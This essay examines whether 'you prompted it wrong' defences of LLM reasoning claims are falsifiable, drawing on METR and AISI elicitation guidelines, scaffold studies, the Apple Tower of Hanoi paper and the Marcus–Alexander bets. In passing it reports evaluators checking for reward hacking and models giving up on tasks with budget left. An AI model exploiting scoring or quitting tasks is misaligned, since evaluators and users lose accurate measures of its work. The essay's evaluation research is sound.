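The transcripts suggest that good commercial software might not help here because Claude Code and Codex are mostly for people who check the work as it happens, while METR's tests run unattended. GPT-5 ended many of its Codex runs by reporting to a nonexistent user and offering to do more. In one task with a limited number of queries, Claude Opus 4.5 used most of them in a script that didn't print the results. METR also found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and it rescored those runs.

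This comparison covers two models, and METR thinks that a version of GPT-5 specialised for Codex might have done better with that scaffold. It also compares only capable scaffolds, since all four let a model run commands and respond to the results. A model without those tools couldn't attempt many of the tasks, so having a scaffold can still matter a great deal, even if refining it further adds little.

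### Failures that remain after more effort

Some failures remain even when testers add reasoning and training. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a very simple task about people standing in a line. The prompt contains shuffled sentences giving the order of each neighbouring pair, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and then a question about whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. The same rule applies however many people are in the line.

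Each problem came in two versions. The second reversed some of the sentences, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffled everything again. For Jiang and Zhai, a competent model should answer both versions correctly at every length. They were testing the claim that every clear prompt works, which a single failure refutes.

GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, got both versions right 97% of the time with four people. With 1,024 people, it answered 77.5% of the original versions correctly (guessing would give 50%) but got both versions right in only 56.8% of the pairs (guessing would give 25%). Replacing "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" lowered its accuracy on the original versions from 93.1% to 70.9% across all lengths. It answered "yes" to 78% of these reworded questions, although "yes" was right only half the time. An average over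 many questions can therefore still depend heavily on wording if they all use the same phrase.

More reasoning removed nearly all errors on lines of up to 1,024 people. The table shows the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the original and rewritten versions.

| Reasoning effort | Up to 1,024 people, original / rewritten | 2,048 people, original / rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% / 82.6% | 67.0% / 67.5% |
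| Low | 97.7% / 96.9% | 64.5% / 53.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% / 98.8% | 85.0% / 61.5% |
| High | 99.9% / 99.4% | 94.0% / 65.0% |

With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 could reliably work out who stands in front of whom in lines of up to 1,024 people, but someone who tested it with reasoning off might have concluded that it couldn't. With 2,048 people, it still got about a third of the rewritten problems wrong at high reasoning effort, and none of its answers had been cut off. The longest problems also presented the information differently, so length alone may not have caused the drop.

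The two people at the ends of the line each appear in only one sentence, so a solver can find the answer from one of those sentences and ignore the rest. These errors therefore don't show a failure at long chains of reasoning. The model may have had trouble finding the right sentence in a very long prompt. A model that could write and run a short program would probably do much better, but the study tried extra reasoning and further training instead.

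A token budget can also distort scores on the same test. A second model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, had reasoning switched on and a limit of 24,000 tokens. Of the problems it finished, it got 100% of the originals and 99.6% of the rewritten ones right. If unfinished answers count as wrong, its scores fall to 87.0% and 79.1%. Both pairs of figures are useful, but only the second fairly describes what a user with that budget would get.

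The effect of further training depended on the method. Jiang and Zhai trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on the same kind of problem with other relations, and kept "in front of" and "behind" for the test. Training on correct answers brought it to 100% on the relations it had practised, but it stayed between 54% and 57% on the new ones, almost exactly where it had started. This fits Kambhampati's suspicion that such training mostly teaches recall. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers that it generates itself, raised accuracy from 55.6% to 81.2% on the original versions and from 53.3% to 75.1% on the rewritten ones. On the longest lines, though, the model's answers to the two versions agreed less often than expected by chance, given its overall mix of yes and no answers.

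### How old are the models in academic papers?

Many published failures come from models that were already behind the best available when researchers tested them. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched for papers published since 2022 that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. They found 18,574 and could measure this gap for 12,668. If a paper tested several models, they generally used the strongest to measure the gap.

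The audit measured the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150. In the September 2026 version, the median paper's model was 10.45 points below the best public model at the time of the test. That is about 1.3 times the 7.9-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9), which came out nine months later. The median gap has been growing by about four points a year.

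The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with available full text stated when the tests took place. The researchers had to estimate the other dates, and estimates that are too late would make the gap look too large. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Papers that report their dates may also be more careful in other ways, so the smaller figure may not hold for the rest.

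Some of the studies of prompting in this section have the same problem. Rudyk and colleagues found that prompting tricks help newer GPT models less. They published in 2026, but the newest OpenAI model they tested was GPT-4o, from 2024. Their finding may well hold for later GPT models.

Gringras and Salahshoor also point out that small shortfalls in elicitation can add up. If nine choices, such as the model, the tools and the prompt, each preserve 95% of the best possible performance, together they preserve only 63%. This assumes that the choices act independently, but as the researchers acknowledge, they often don't, because a larger budget can partly make up for a worse scaffold.

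The audit shows that readers often can't judge how far a paper's result applies. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the specific models tested. Among full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% said whether it was on. GPT-5.4 scored either 77.1% or 99.9% on the ordering task, depending only on that setting. The audit doesn't show that any paper's conclusion was wrong, since nobody reran the tests on better models.

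## Does "you prompted it wrong" make claims of reasoning unfalsifiable?

Claims of reasoning become unfalsifiable if their defenders give this reply after every failure. Suppose someone defends the claim that a model can reason by counting every puzzle it solves as reasoning and blaming every failure on the person who wrote the prompt. No result can then count against the claim, so the model's successes no longer test it. If a critic tries ten more prompts and the model fails each time, the defender can give the same reply to all ten.

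The reply is sometimes right. Marcus's prompt about growing up in Trenton didn't ask the question he had in mind. A newer version of the reply is that the tester gave up too soon. Willison (2025), in *Is the LLM response wrong*, describes an example from Mike Caulfield, who teaches people to check online claims. Google's AI search usually handled a common piece of misinformation correctly but occasionally got it wrong. Caulfield also showed a follow-up question that asked for the evidence for and against a photograph being real. The response began without taking a side and correctly concluded that the photo was fake. The question asked about both sides, so it didn't give the answer away.

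### One example or a pattern?

In June 2022, Scott Alexander showed that a newer GPT-3 got most of the published failures right. Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, accepted this but didn't think it mattered much, because he cared about general kinds of failure and the prompts were only samples. He and Davis had sorted their examples under headings such as physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects, and he thought that GPT-3 and its successors still had all of these problems. This is a reasonable way to use examples, since correct answers to the sampled prompts don't show that the general problems are gone.

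Marcus also argued that a system this easy to break isn't trustworthy, even if each failure has a fix. If one badly chosen word can make a model fail, a user who doesn't know which words to avoid can't depend on it. A defender who replies "you prompted it wrong" may save the claim that the model can do the task, but concedes that it doesn't do the task reliably.

Davis first tried "Let's think step by step" when it was new and many people were praising it as the way to prompt GPT-3. He added it to a question about when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again. GPT-3 wrote that a new cow takes nine months to be born and answered nine months.

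Marcus offered to bet that within a day of getting full access to GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, he and Davis would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined because he also expected them to find plenty. The bet shows a weakness in the argument from patterns. "Some prompts break this model" is an existential claim, like "some prompt works", so no number of correct answers can refute it. To make the pattern testable, Marcus would have to predict how often the model would fail on questions that someone else chooses.

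In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, a second reply to Alexander, Marcus called the failures evidence that researchers should consider other approaches, but he didn't claim to have proved anything. He put the probability that AI needs a fundamentally new approach at 90%, compared with Alexander's 60%. He also said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a future GPT-10 that was just a bigger GPT-3 could follow whole novels and films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives.

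### Mossel's "refutability gap"

The mathematician Elchanan Mossel makes the charge of unfalsifiability more formally in *The Refutability Gap* (2026). He appeals to Popper's principle that a scientific statement must be open to refutation, and argues that recent reports of language models discovering new science don't meet it. He doesn't discuss the reply about prompts, but he also worries about claims that outsiders can't test.

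Mossel has four main complaints. Outsiders can't search the training data, so they can't tell whether a discovery was already in it. Companies keep updating their models, so even the original researchers may not be able to repeat an experiment. Researchers generally don't publish the full conversation with the model, which might show that a person supplied the important idea. They also tend not to report failed attempts or what the same people could have done without AI.

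Mossel's most detailed example is a 2025 project in which a team from Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao applied the AI system AlphaEvolve to 67 research problems. He praises the choice of problems and the limited time frame. But the team did not report its full history of prompts and failures, or the total computing power it used. He also worries that something one researcher learned could have entered another's session, which would make a discovery look more independent than it was.

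As a remedy, he wants researchers to publish four things before anyone accepts an AI system's discovery as scientifically valid: the training code, the complete training data in searchable form, the model, and the full log of prompts and responses that led to the discovery.

The log would be very useful because it would expose the Clever Hans effect. But none of the four items clearly covers failed attempts, which readers need to estimate a success rate. Requiring the other three would also rule out every discovery made with a leading commercial model. That is too strict, since a mathematician can check a proof without knowing anything about the system that wrote it.

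Most of Mossel's complaints show that the claims are hard to check, not that they are impossible to refute. His own examples include claims that critics undermined. DeepMind reported in 2022 that its AlphaTensor system had discovered new methods for multiplying matrices, and other researchers showed that standard search techniques could find some of them. A 2023 study credited an AI system with 2.2 million new crystal structures, and chemists later showed that many were unstable or trivial variations on known compounds. Critics could do this because the claims were specific. "This model can reason" is much vaguer, and publishing the training data wouldn't make it more precise.

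In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) similarly objected that OpenAI had not explained the procedure behind its October 2026 mathematics release, the model's design or how often it failed. He thought the report gave almost no way to tell whether the model was a real step towards general intelligence or just a clever use of proof-checking software. The total of about 4,000 problems gives a rough failure rate, but only OpenAI can answer his other questions.

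### Can sceptics protect their claim in the same way?

In *My Bet*, Alexander describes a cycle that starts when someone releases an AI that does amazing things. A critic, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at some trivial tasks and argues that these require true intelligence. A bigger model of the same kind then does them, and the critics make the same argument about slightly harder tasks. If a task stops counting as a test of reasoning as soon as a model solves it, no success can refute the claim that models can't reason.

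Alexander was careful not to conclude that Marcus was wrong. He imagined an improved version of ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, that fixed whatever mistake a critic had last pointed out. The critic could still be right that it wasn't intelligent. The cycle shows only that the published failures were poor evidence of a permanent limit.

Marcus's recent position is a good test of whether he is in such a cycle. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems, with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called this "truly, genuinely amazing". But he gave much of the credit to Alpöge, who guided the work for months, and to Lean, a program that checks proofs, and its library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. He doubts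 that the success will carry over to biology or business, because few other fields have a comparable library. He compared the proof to IBM's Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997.

In 2022 Marcus had already put the probability that AI would need to include symbol manipulation, the kind of explicit rule-following that Lean uses, at 80%, so this argument isn't simply an excuse invented after the fact. But his promise about GPT-10 applies only to a bigger GPT-3 with nothing else added. Companies now train their models differently and give them tools, so nobody may ever run that test. He could make his present view easier to refute by naming a task outside mathematics, with no automatic checker, that he expects models to keep failing until a certain date.

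Dates matter because the models change quickly. In *Retroactively Validated Hype*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) observes that a company may claim that its AI can do something it can't, and the claim may come true a year later. He discusses an experiment in which the economist Gary Smith told OpenAI's o1 about a version of tic-tac-toe with the board rotated by 90 degrees. The rotation doesn't change the game, but o1's answer was that rotating the board to the left would be harder for expert players.

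Gelman wondered whether telling the model to focus on the question would have helped, but said he didn't know. His readers mostly tried newer models instead. One reported that GPT-5.2, with reasoning on, immediately identified the trick in a similar question about chess. Another found that the fast version of Google's Gemini 3 failed on the chess question but the reasoning version identified the mistake. This reader also pointed out that the question and its solution were both online by then. Like Alexander's retest, these results don't show that the original prompt was bad. Anyone making a claim about what a model can do should name the model, because a later model's success may make an earlier false claim look true.

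### Other explanations for a failure

Prompting can still be a legitimate way to study models. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, compare it to behavioural science, in which researchers change what a subject encounters and observe how it responds. They distinguish prompt engineering, which only looks for the prompt with the best score, from prompt science, which must make falsifiable claims. One of their examples is the claim that adding "let's think step by step" improves accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. Such claims can fail, as the replication by Vaugrante and colleagues showed.

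Another of their examples is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Researchers found that GPT-4 could decode such messages but had trouble encoding them. It also did much better with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common online, than with other shifts. A critic and a defender who had each tried only one message might never have settled their disagreement. The researchers found where the ability stopped by varying the shift.

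Holtzman and Tan also argue that a language model can answer questions only in combination with a prompt and a sampling method, so if a better prompt improves the score, the improvement belongs to the whole system. But then the failures belong to the whole system too, and a defender can't credit the model for its successes and blame only the prompt for its failures. They even think that difficulty in describing a task to a model is a strong sign that the model lacks an accurate representation of the concepts involved, which is incompatible with the strong reading.

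*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a good rule for interpreting a failure: it supports the conclusion that a model lacks an ability only if there is no equally good explanation on which the model has it. They think failing a new version of a task can still be a reason to become less confident that a model has the ability, just as a tutor should become less confident that a student understands arithmetic if the student does well on that tutor's tests but no better than chance on everyone else's.

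Grzankowski and colleagues' main example is counting the r's in "strawberry", which many models have got wrong. They attribute the mistake to the model receiving chunks of text rather than individual letters, much as Gwern explained GPT-3's poor rhymes. They compare this to a problem with perception, not thought. Many people also make a strange mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. They answer "two", although it was Noah's ark, and nobody concludes from this that they can't reason.

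The rule is sensible, but a clever defender can nearly always think of some explanation for a failure. The explanation about "strawberry" deserves attention because anyone can test it. If the chunks are the problem, the model should do better when the tester puts spaces between the letters. GPT-3 still failed Gwern's parity test after a similar change.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song et al., 2026) surveys many failures, with root causes and ways to reduce each type. Marcus cited the survey in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed* as evidence of how widespread the problems are. A defender of the claim that models reason could cite it too, because each known cause suggests a better test.

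### A test from Lakatos

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists are often right to keep a good theory after a failed prediction. In a 1970 essay, he described how they protect a theory's central claims by changing the assumptions around them. He considered such a change progress if it predicted something new, especially if the prediction came true. If it only explained the failure away, he considered it ad hoc.

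Urbain Le Verrier twice defended Newton's theory of gravity by proposing an undiscovered planet. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as the theory predicted, so he calculated where a planet pulling on it would be. In 1846, astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within about one degree of that position. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Nobody ever confirmed that Vulcan existed, and in 1915 Einstein explained the orbit without it. Vulcan was still a respectable idea because astronomers could look for it, but it would have become an excuse if Le Verrier had said that the planet was invisible.

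By the same standard, "you prompted it wrong" is a legitimate reply if the defender does three things:

1. They name a specific cause of the failure.
2. They predict which change will remove the failure, and the change doesn't supply the answer.
3. They check the prediction on new items of the same kind.

Sceptics can use the same test. Someone who thinks a success came from memory should say what the model remembered, predict which change will make it fail, and test that prediction on new problems. Kambhampati's group did so when it renamed the objects and actions in its block-stacking puzzles.

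Alexander's post has an example that partly passes. One of Marcus's prompts described someone leaving their keys at a pub and going home, and ended with "My keys are now". GPT-3 continued with "in my purse". Alexander blamed the word "now", which suggests that the keys have moved, and the lack of any sign that this was a reasoning problem. With his first rewording, GPT-3 answered that the keys would be gone the next morning, which is debatable. When he rewrote the prompt as a question and answer, GPT-3 answered that they were on the table in the bar. He named a plausible cause, but he needed two attempts and didn't report trying the new format on other lost objects.

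Passing the test once shouldn't protect a claim forever. Lakatos imagined an astronomer who can't find the planet he predicted and suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding it. When a satellite finds no cloud, he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the instruments. Each suggestion is testable, so he never breaks the rules. But someone who defends a claim of reasoning by naming five causes for a model's failures, and sees all five corrections fail, should be much less confident than at the start.

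### Chimpanzees and the begging tests

Animal researchers have had a similar dispute. In 1996 Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy published a series of experiments on whether young chimpanzees understand that people see things. The chimpanzees had learned to beg for food by reaching towards a person, and could now beg from either of two people, only one of whom could see them. In one test, for example, one person wore a blindfold over her eyes and the other wore one over her mouth. In another, one person had a bucket over her head and the other held a bucket on her shoulder.

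The chimpanzees mostly begged from both people equally often. They did choose correctly when one person faced them and the other had her back turned, but a preference for people's fronts could explain that. They improved at some other tests with practice. Povinelli and Eddy thought the chimpanzees were learning rules about postures and faces without understanding sight.

Brian Hare and colleagues replied in 2000 with a different test. They suspected that begging was an unnatural task for chimpanzees, which normally compete for food and rarely help each other find it. They put a dominant and a lower-ranking chimpanzee on opposite sides of a room with two pieces of food. Both animals could see one piece, but a barrier hid the other from the dominant. The lower-ranking chimpanzees went for the hidden piece more often. They had a short head start, so they weren't just reacting to where the dominant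 went. When the researchers used a transparent barrier, the preference disappeared.

This reply passes the test well. Hare and colleagues named a cause, changed the task to remove it, and added controls that could have exposed a simpler explanation. The following year, they found in a new experiment that lower-ranking chimpanzees also took account of whether the dominant chimpanzee had watched someone hide the food.

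In 2002 Povinelli and a colleague reported that they could not reproduce the main result. Juliane Bräuer and colleagues replied in 2007 with another version of "you tested it wrong". They argued that the layout of the 2002 experiment had made the situation less competitive, and they obtained the original result again with a different layout.

Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk published a deeper objection in 2003. A chimpanzee might have learned that dominant chimpanzees go for food that has nothing in front of it, without having any idea of seeing. In 2019 Fumihiro Kano and colleagues tried to rule this out by giving apes experience with one of two barriers that looked the same from a distance, though only one was see-through up close. The apes' eye movements suggested that they used this experience to predict what a person behind the barrier would do.

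So the begging tests had made chimpanzees look less capable than they were, but researchers could still argue about what the later successes showed. The first result also remained useful because it correctly showed that, when begging, those chimpanzees didn't take account of what people could see.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, a team at Apple led by Parshin Shojaee and Iman Mirzadeh published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which used four puzzles of adjustable difficulty to test models that reason before they answer. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models had to list every move, and a single wrong move counted as failure. On all four puzzles, accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. The models also wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles,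 even though they had tokens left. The team suggested that the models were facing a fundamental barrier to general reasoning.

The paper drew several objections that named a checkable cause. One was that the answers were too long. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not?* quotes a critic who wrote that every model would score zero with more than 13 discs, because none could write that much. A puzzle with n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves. If each move takes about ten tokens, the list of moves alone has these lengths:

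| Discs | Moves | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 630 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10,000 |
| 13 | 8,191 | about 82,000 |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 328,000 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in the study, had a limit of 64,000 tokens, so the critic was right about the largest puzzles. But Marcus points out in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that models already failed on the eight-disc puzzle, which takes only 255 moves.

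Another critic, Alex Lawsen, asked for a short program that would solve the puzzle, so the models didn't need to write a long answer. According to the news site Fudzilla, Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's o3 could handle 15 discs this way. This is the right kind of check, though the program appears in many textbooks and the models may have remembered it. Marcus compared this approach to using software in an exam meant to test whether a student understands calculus. He also counted it as a victory for his own view, since code is symbolic.

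Lawsen had written his article partly as a joke, with Claude as co-author. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, reported that the article contained several mathematical errors. Those errors are a good reason not to rely on its calculations, but anyone can repeat the request for a program. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, also blamed the experimental setup, and argued that the models lacked the means to act rather than the ability to reason.

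Another objection was that the models gave up. One critic reran the Tower of Hanoi and found that with nine or more discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that listing every move would take too many tokens. It gave the correct general method, followed by a wrong list of moves. Giving up could explain why the models wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles, but not why they failed with eight discs.

Critics also found a mistake in River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be together. The paper's main text gives the boat three seats for the larger puzzles, which makes them impossible with six or more pairs. But Claude had already failed with three pairs, who can cross in 11 trips in a two-seat boat.

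Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested two of these objections in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, published in July 2025. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi moves in stages to keep each answer short, but the model still had trouble at around eight discs. On River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles, and the model solved some with more than 100 pairs. These puzzles are easier than their size suggests, because a solvable puzzle that large needs a boat with at least four seats, and one pair can then ferry all the others across in turn. The result confirms that impossible puzzles caused some of the failures, but it doesn't explain the failure with three pairs.

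A steady error rate could explain the sudden collapse at eight discs. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete six discs 53% of the time, eight discs 8% of the time and ten discs almost never. The model would still be bad at the task, but nothing special would happen between six and eight discs. The Apple team found that including the correct method in the prompt made little difference, which fits this explanation, because a model can know the method and still make slips. A tester could check this by measuring whether the error rate per move is the same at every size.

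Reasoning models soon won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Quanta Magazine describes the whiplash of seeing this after reading the Apple paper. But a medal doesn't explain why another model failed with eight discs. The defenders' best replies came from changing the puzzle and running it again, though some of those replies were wrong.

### Who has to prove what?

People often defend one claim with evidence for another. In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) discussed a paper whose title claimed that GPT can solve mathematical problems without a calculator. The paper's model, trained on 50 million arithmetic records, still made mistakes in multiplication. Marcus wrote that the title's claim was true only in the sense that he can shoot free throws in the NBA, since he might sometimes sink one. He added that a 70% success rate would be great for free throws but is terrible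 for multiplication.

Someone who says that a model can do a task should provide a prompt and settings that others can use to repeat the success on new items. "You prompted it wrong" is such a claim, because it implies that a better prompt exists. Whoever says this should write that prompt, which usually takes a few minutes. Asking the critic to find it is unfair, because the search might never end.

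The reply "you prompted it wrong" is even less fair when the critic has no access to the model. A company that denies critics access can't reasonably complain that they tried too few prompts. Marcus and Davis depended on favours to test GPT-3 and didn't like to ask for too many. Marcus compared their testing to a game of twenty questions, which could give them a good hunch but not certainty about any one example.

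Showing that a model cannot do a task is much harder, because a model can fail with many kinds of prompts and still have the ability. The Apple team had good evidence that the models it tested couldn't reliably list the moves for eight or more discs without tools, but not that the models faced a fundamental barrier to reasoning. A critic who says only that nobody has demonstrated an ability doesn't have to show that the model lacks it.

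Someone who claims that a model does a task reliably needs to show its success rate on ordinary requests written by other people. Pointing to a better prompt answers a reported failure only if ordinary users would know to use that prompt. A company that sells a model for bookkeeping is claiming reliability, so it should have to show how often the model gets the accounts right, even if some prompt would have prevented each mistake customers find.

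## How can the effort be fixed before the test?

A critic and a defender can avoid most arguments about bad prompts by agreeing on the prompts, tools, budgets and retries before the test. If the model then fails, the defender can't discount the failure by asking for one more prompt. Researchers do something similar when they pre-register a study by publishing its hypotheses, methods and stopping rules before they collect data.

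Without an agreement, either side can get the result it expects by choosing what to publish. Suppose a model answers one kind of question correctly 80% of the time. A critic who tries ten such questions has an 89% chance of finding at least one failure. A defender who makes ten attempts at a task the model gets right 20% of the time has the same chance of finding at least one success. Neither has to be dishonest, but readers would learn much more if both had promised to report all ten results.

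### METR's guidelines

In March 2024 METR published guidelines on how hard evaluators should try before they accept a failure. It wanted a score that reflects what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without making evaluators do all of that work. So the guidelines separate failures that someone could easily fix from those that might be real limits.

The evaluators first divide their tasks into a development set, for improving the prompts and tools, and a test set, for the final score. They give the model some basic help, including light training to follow instructions and a scaffold that lets it reason in writing, run commands and manage long tasks. They then run it on the development set, examine its failures and sort them into three types.

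| Type of failure | Example | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix and unrelated to ability | A bug cuts off the task instructions | Fix it and rerun the task, continue from that point, or count the run as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off: easy to fix here, but the fix may cause trouble elsewhere | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it like a spurious failure, or try to fix it on the development set and let any later failures stand |

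The evaluators keep improving the set-up until they have fixed every spurious failure on the development set and addressed all the major types of failure. If new types keep appearing, they can stop after addressing the five most important. They then move to the test set, where they still fix spurious failures but count the real ones, even if someone has an idea for another prompt.

Spurious failures are hard to tell from real ones. METR thinks a failure caused by a model's habits is probably spurious if the model keeps erring in the same direction and an attentive person with no special knowledge could spot and correct the problem. Regularly giving up with most of its tokens left is one example. But if the model sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens an approach will need, METR counts that as a real failure.

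Counting a spurious failure as a success makes sense for safety evaluators, who mainly worry about underrating a model. In a dispute about reasoning, though, it is too generous to the defender, because a model that refused to attempt a problem might have got it wrong anyway. The tester should instead fix the cause of the failure and run the problem again.

METR also recommends that a third party read the transcripts to check that evaluators have handled the failures properly. If the development score is much higher than the test score, the evaluators may have tailored their set-up to the practice tasks. The evaluators should also declare that they know of no easy way to greatly improve the result. Ideally, another team then tries to find one.

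METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the types of failure behave as it expected. The limit of five is especially questionable, since the sixth problem might be easy to fix.

METR still follows the same general plan. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current results, evaluators choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set, then run the model six times on each task in a larger test set. Afterwards they check whether the model had enough tokens and look for reward hacking, where a model gets credit by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. The page doesn't mention the top-five rule, so readers can't tell exactly when the preparation ends.

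The six runs help separate bad luck from consistent failure. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced its own checklist in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. It recommends that researchers establish a baseline, decide what kind of analysis they will do and run a pilot study. They should also keep test material out of the data they use to improve the model, and report negative results as well as positive ones. The baseline is particularly useful in a dispute, because without it nobody can say how much the extra effort added.

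The checklist also covers fixing egregious failures and exhausting the prompting techniques that could help. The second item is a weak stopping rule, because someone can always invent another technique. AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and treats its more creative parts as evolving norms.

### A pre-registered study

Before collecting any data, the independent researcher Starace (2026) published a plan for comparing three scaffolds in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. GAIA is a benchmark of tasks for a general assistant, such as searching the web and reading files. Starace used 53 tasks from its easiest level and 86 from the next. With five models and three attempts at each task, the plan called for 6,255 runs.

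One scaffold was ReAct, the simple loop that METR also uses. Another, Planner-Actor-Rater, had separate roles for planning the work, doing it and reviewing it. In the last, planner-then-executor, the model wrote a complete plan before it could use any tools. Starace made four predictions:

1. Changing the scaffold would move at least one model's Level 1 score by ten percentage points or more.
2. The strongest models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) would depend less on the scaffold than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5.
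3. Planner-Actor-Rater would beat ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1.
4. Planner-then-executor would do best on tasks that involve reading files.

Starace's software repeated runs that crashed or failed to start, but not runs that ended in a wrong answer. Repeating those too would have inflated the scores. A model that is right half the time would appear to be right 75% of the time if it got a second chance at each wrong answer.

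The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each model's results with its best and worst scaffolds. A software fault ended many of the Claude runs early, so Starace calculated the results with and without those runs.

| Model | Level 1, faulty runs excluded | Level 2, faulty runs excluded | Level 2, faulty runs counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
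| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The first prediction was correct. The largest gap was for Opus at Level 2, which scored 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater and 56% with ReAct.

Starace rejected the second prediction because Opus, the strongest Claude model, gained the most from the more structured scaffolds at Level 2. In the table, however, the prediction held for all three strong models at Level 1 and, with the faulty runs excluded, for Gemini and GPT-5.5 at Level 2. Opus, the clear exception, shows that a stronger model can still depend heavily on its scaffold, but not that stronger models generally depend on it more.

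The third prediction held at Level 2 only for the Claude models. The fourth failed, because only one of ten comparisons supported it, and that result disappeared when Starace excluded the faulty runs. The test was weak, because it had just 16 tasks with documents, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 already solved all the Level 2 ones with ReAct.

The study departed from its plan in several ways. Starace had intended to turn reasoning on but left it off because the costs were unpredictable, so the scores don't show what these models can do at their best. Only 5,907 of the runs finished. Starace also skipped a planned test on questions with secret answers, which would have helped rule out memorisation.

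The most important departure was that the scaffolds had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor, so the 28-point gap reflects both the tools and the scaffold. Both structured scaffolds gave Opus a similar advantage over ReAct in Starace's statistical model, so their shared tools may explain much of it. Haiku's Level 1 result is better evidence about the effect of the scaffold, because Haiku did clearly worse with planner-then-executor than with Planner-Actor-Rater, which had the same tools.

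The faulty runs are harder to deal with. Counting them as wrong answers penalizes the scaffold for an unrelated fault and halves Opus's gap to 14 points. But leaving them out may make the gap too large, because the fault arose when a model fetched web pages, so the lost runs may have been on harder questions than average. The plan could hardly have covered this. The next best option was to report both results and list the departures from the plan, as Starace did, so readers can see which conclusions depend on them.

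### A bet on image models

A bet can serve the same purpose with much less paperwork. In June 2022, the image model DALL-E 2 could draw most of the things in a prompt but often combined them wrongly. Alexander expected slightly better models to solve this soon. As he recounted in *My Bet*, a commenter called Vitor thought the failures showed that such systems had no real internal model of the world.

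*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the full terms of Alexander's bet with Vitor. On 1 June 2025, they would give five prompts to the best image model either of them could access, chosen by Alexander. One prompt asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, and another for a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. The model would make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. Otherwise Vitor would win. Gwern would settle any disagreement.

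Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, scoring Google's Imagen at three out of five. Imagen wouldn't draw people, so he had replaced the humans in the prompts with robots. Another Google model, Parti, passed two prompts and got a third right on the eleventh picture, but only the first ten counted.

Readers objected that Imagen's pictures weren't quite right. Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a data-labeling company, asked his team to judge them, and they passed only one. The llama's bell was unclear, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait. In January 2024, *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024) reported that two newer models still fell short. The better one, DALL-E 3, passed two prompts.

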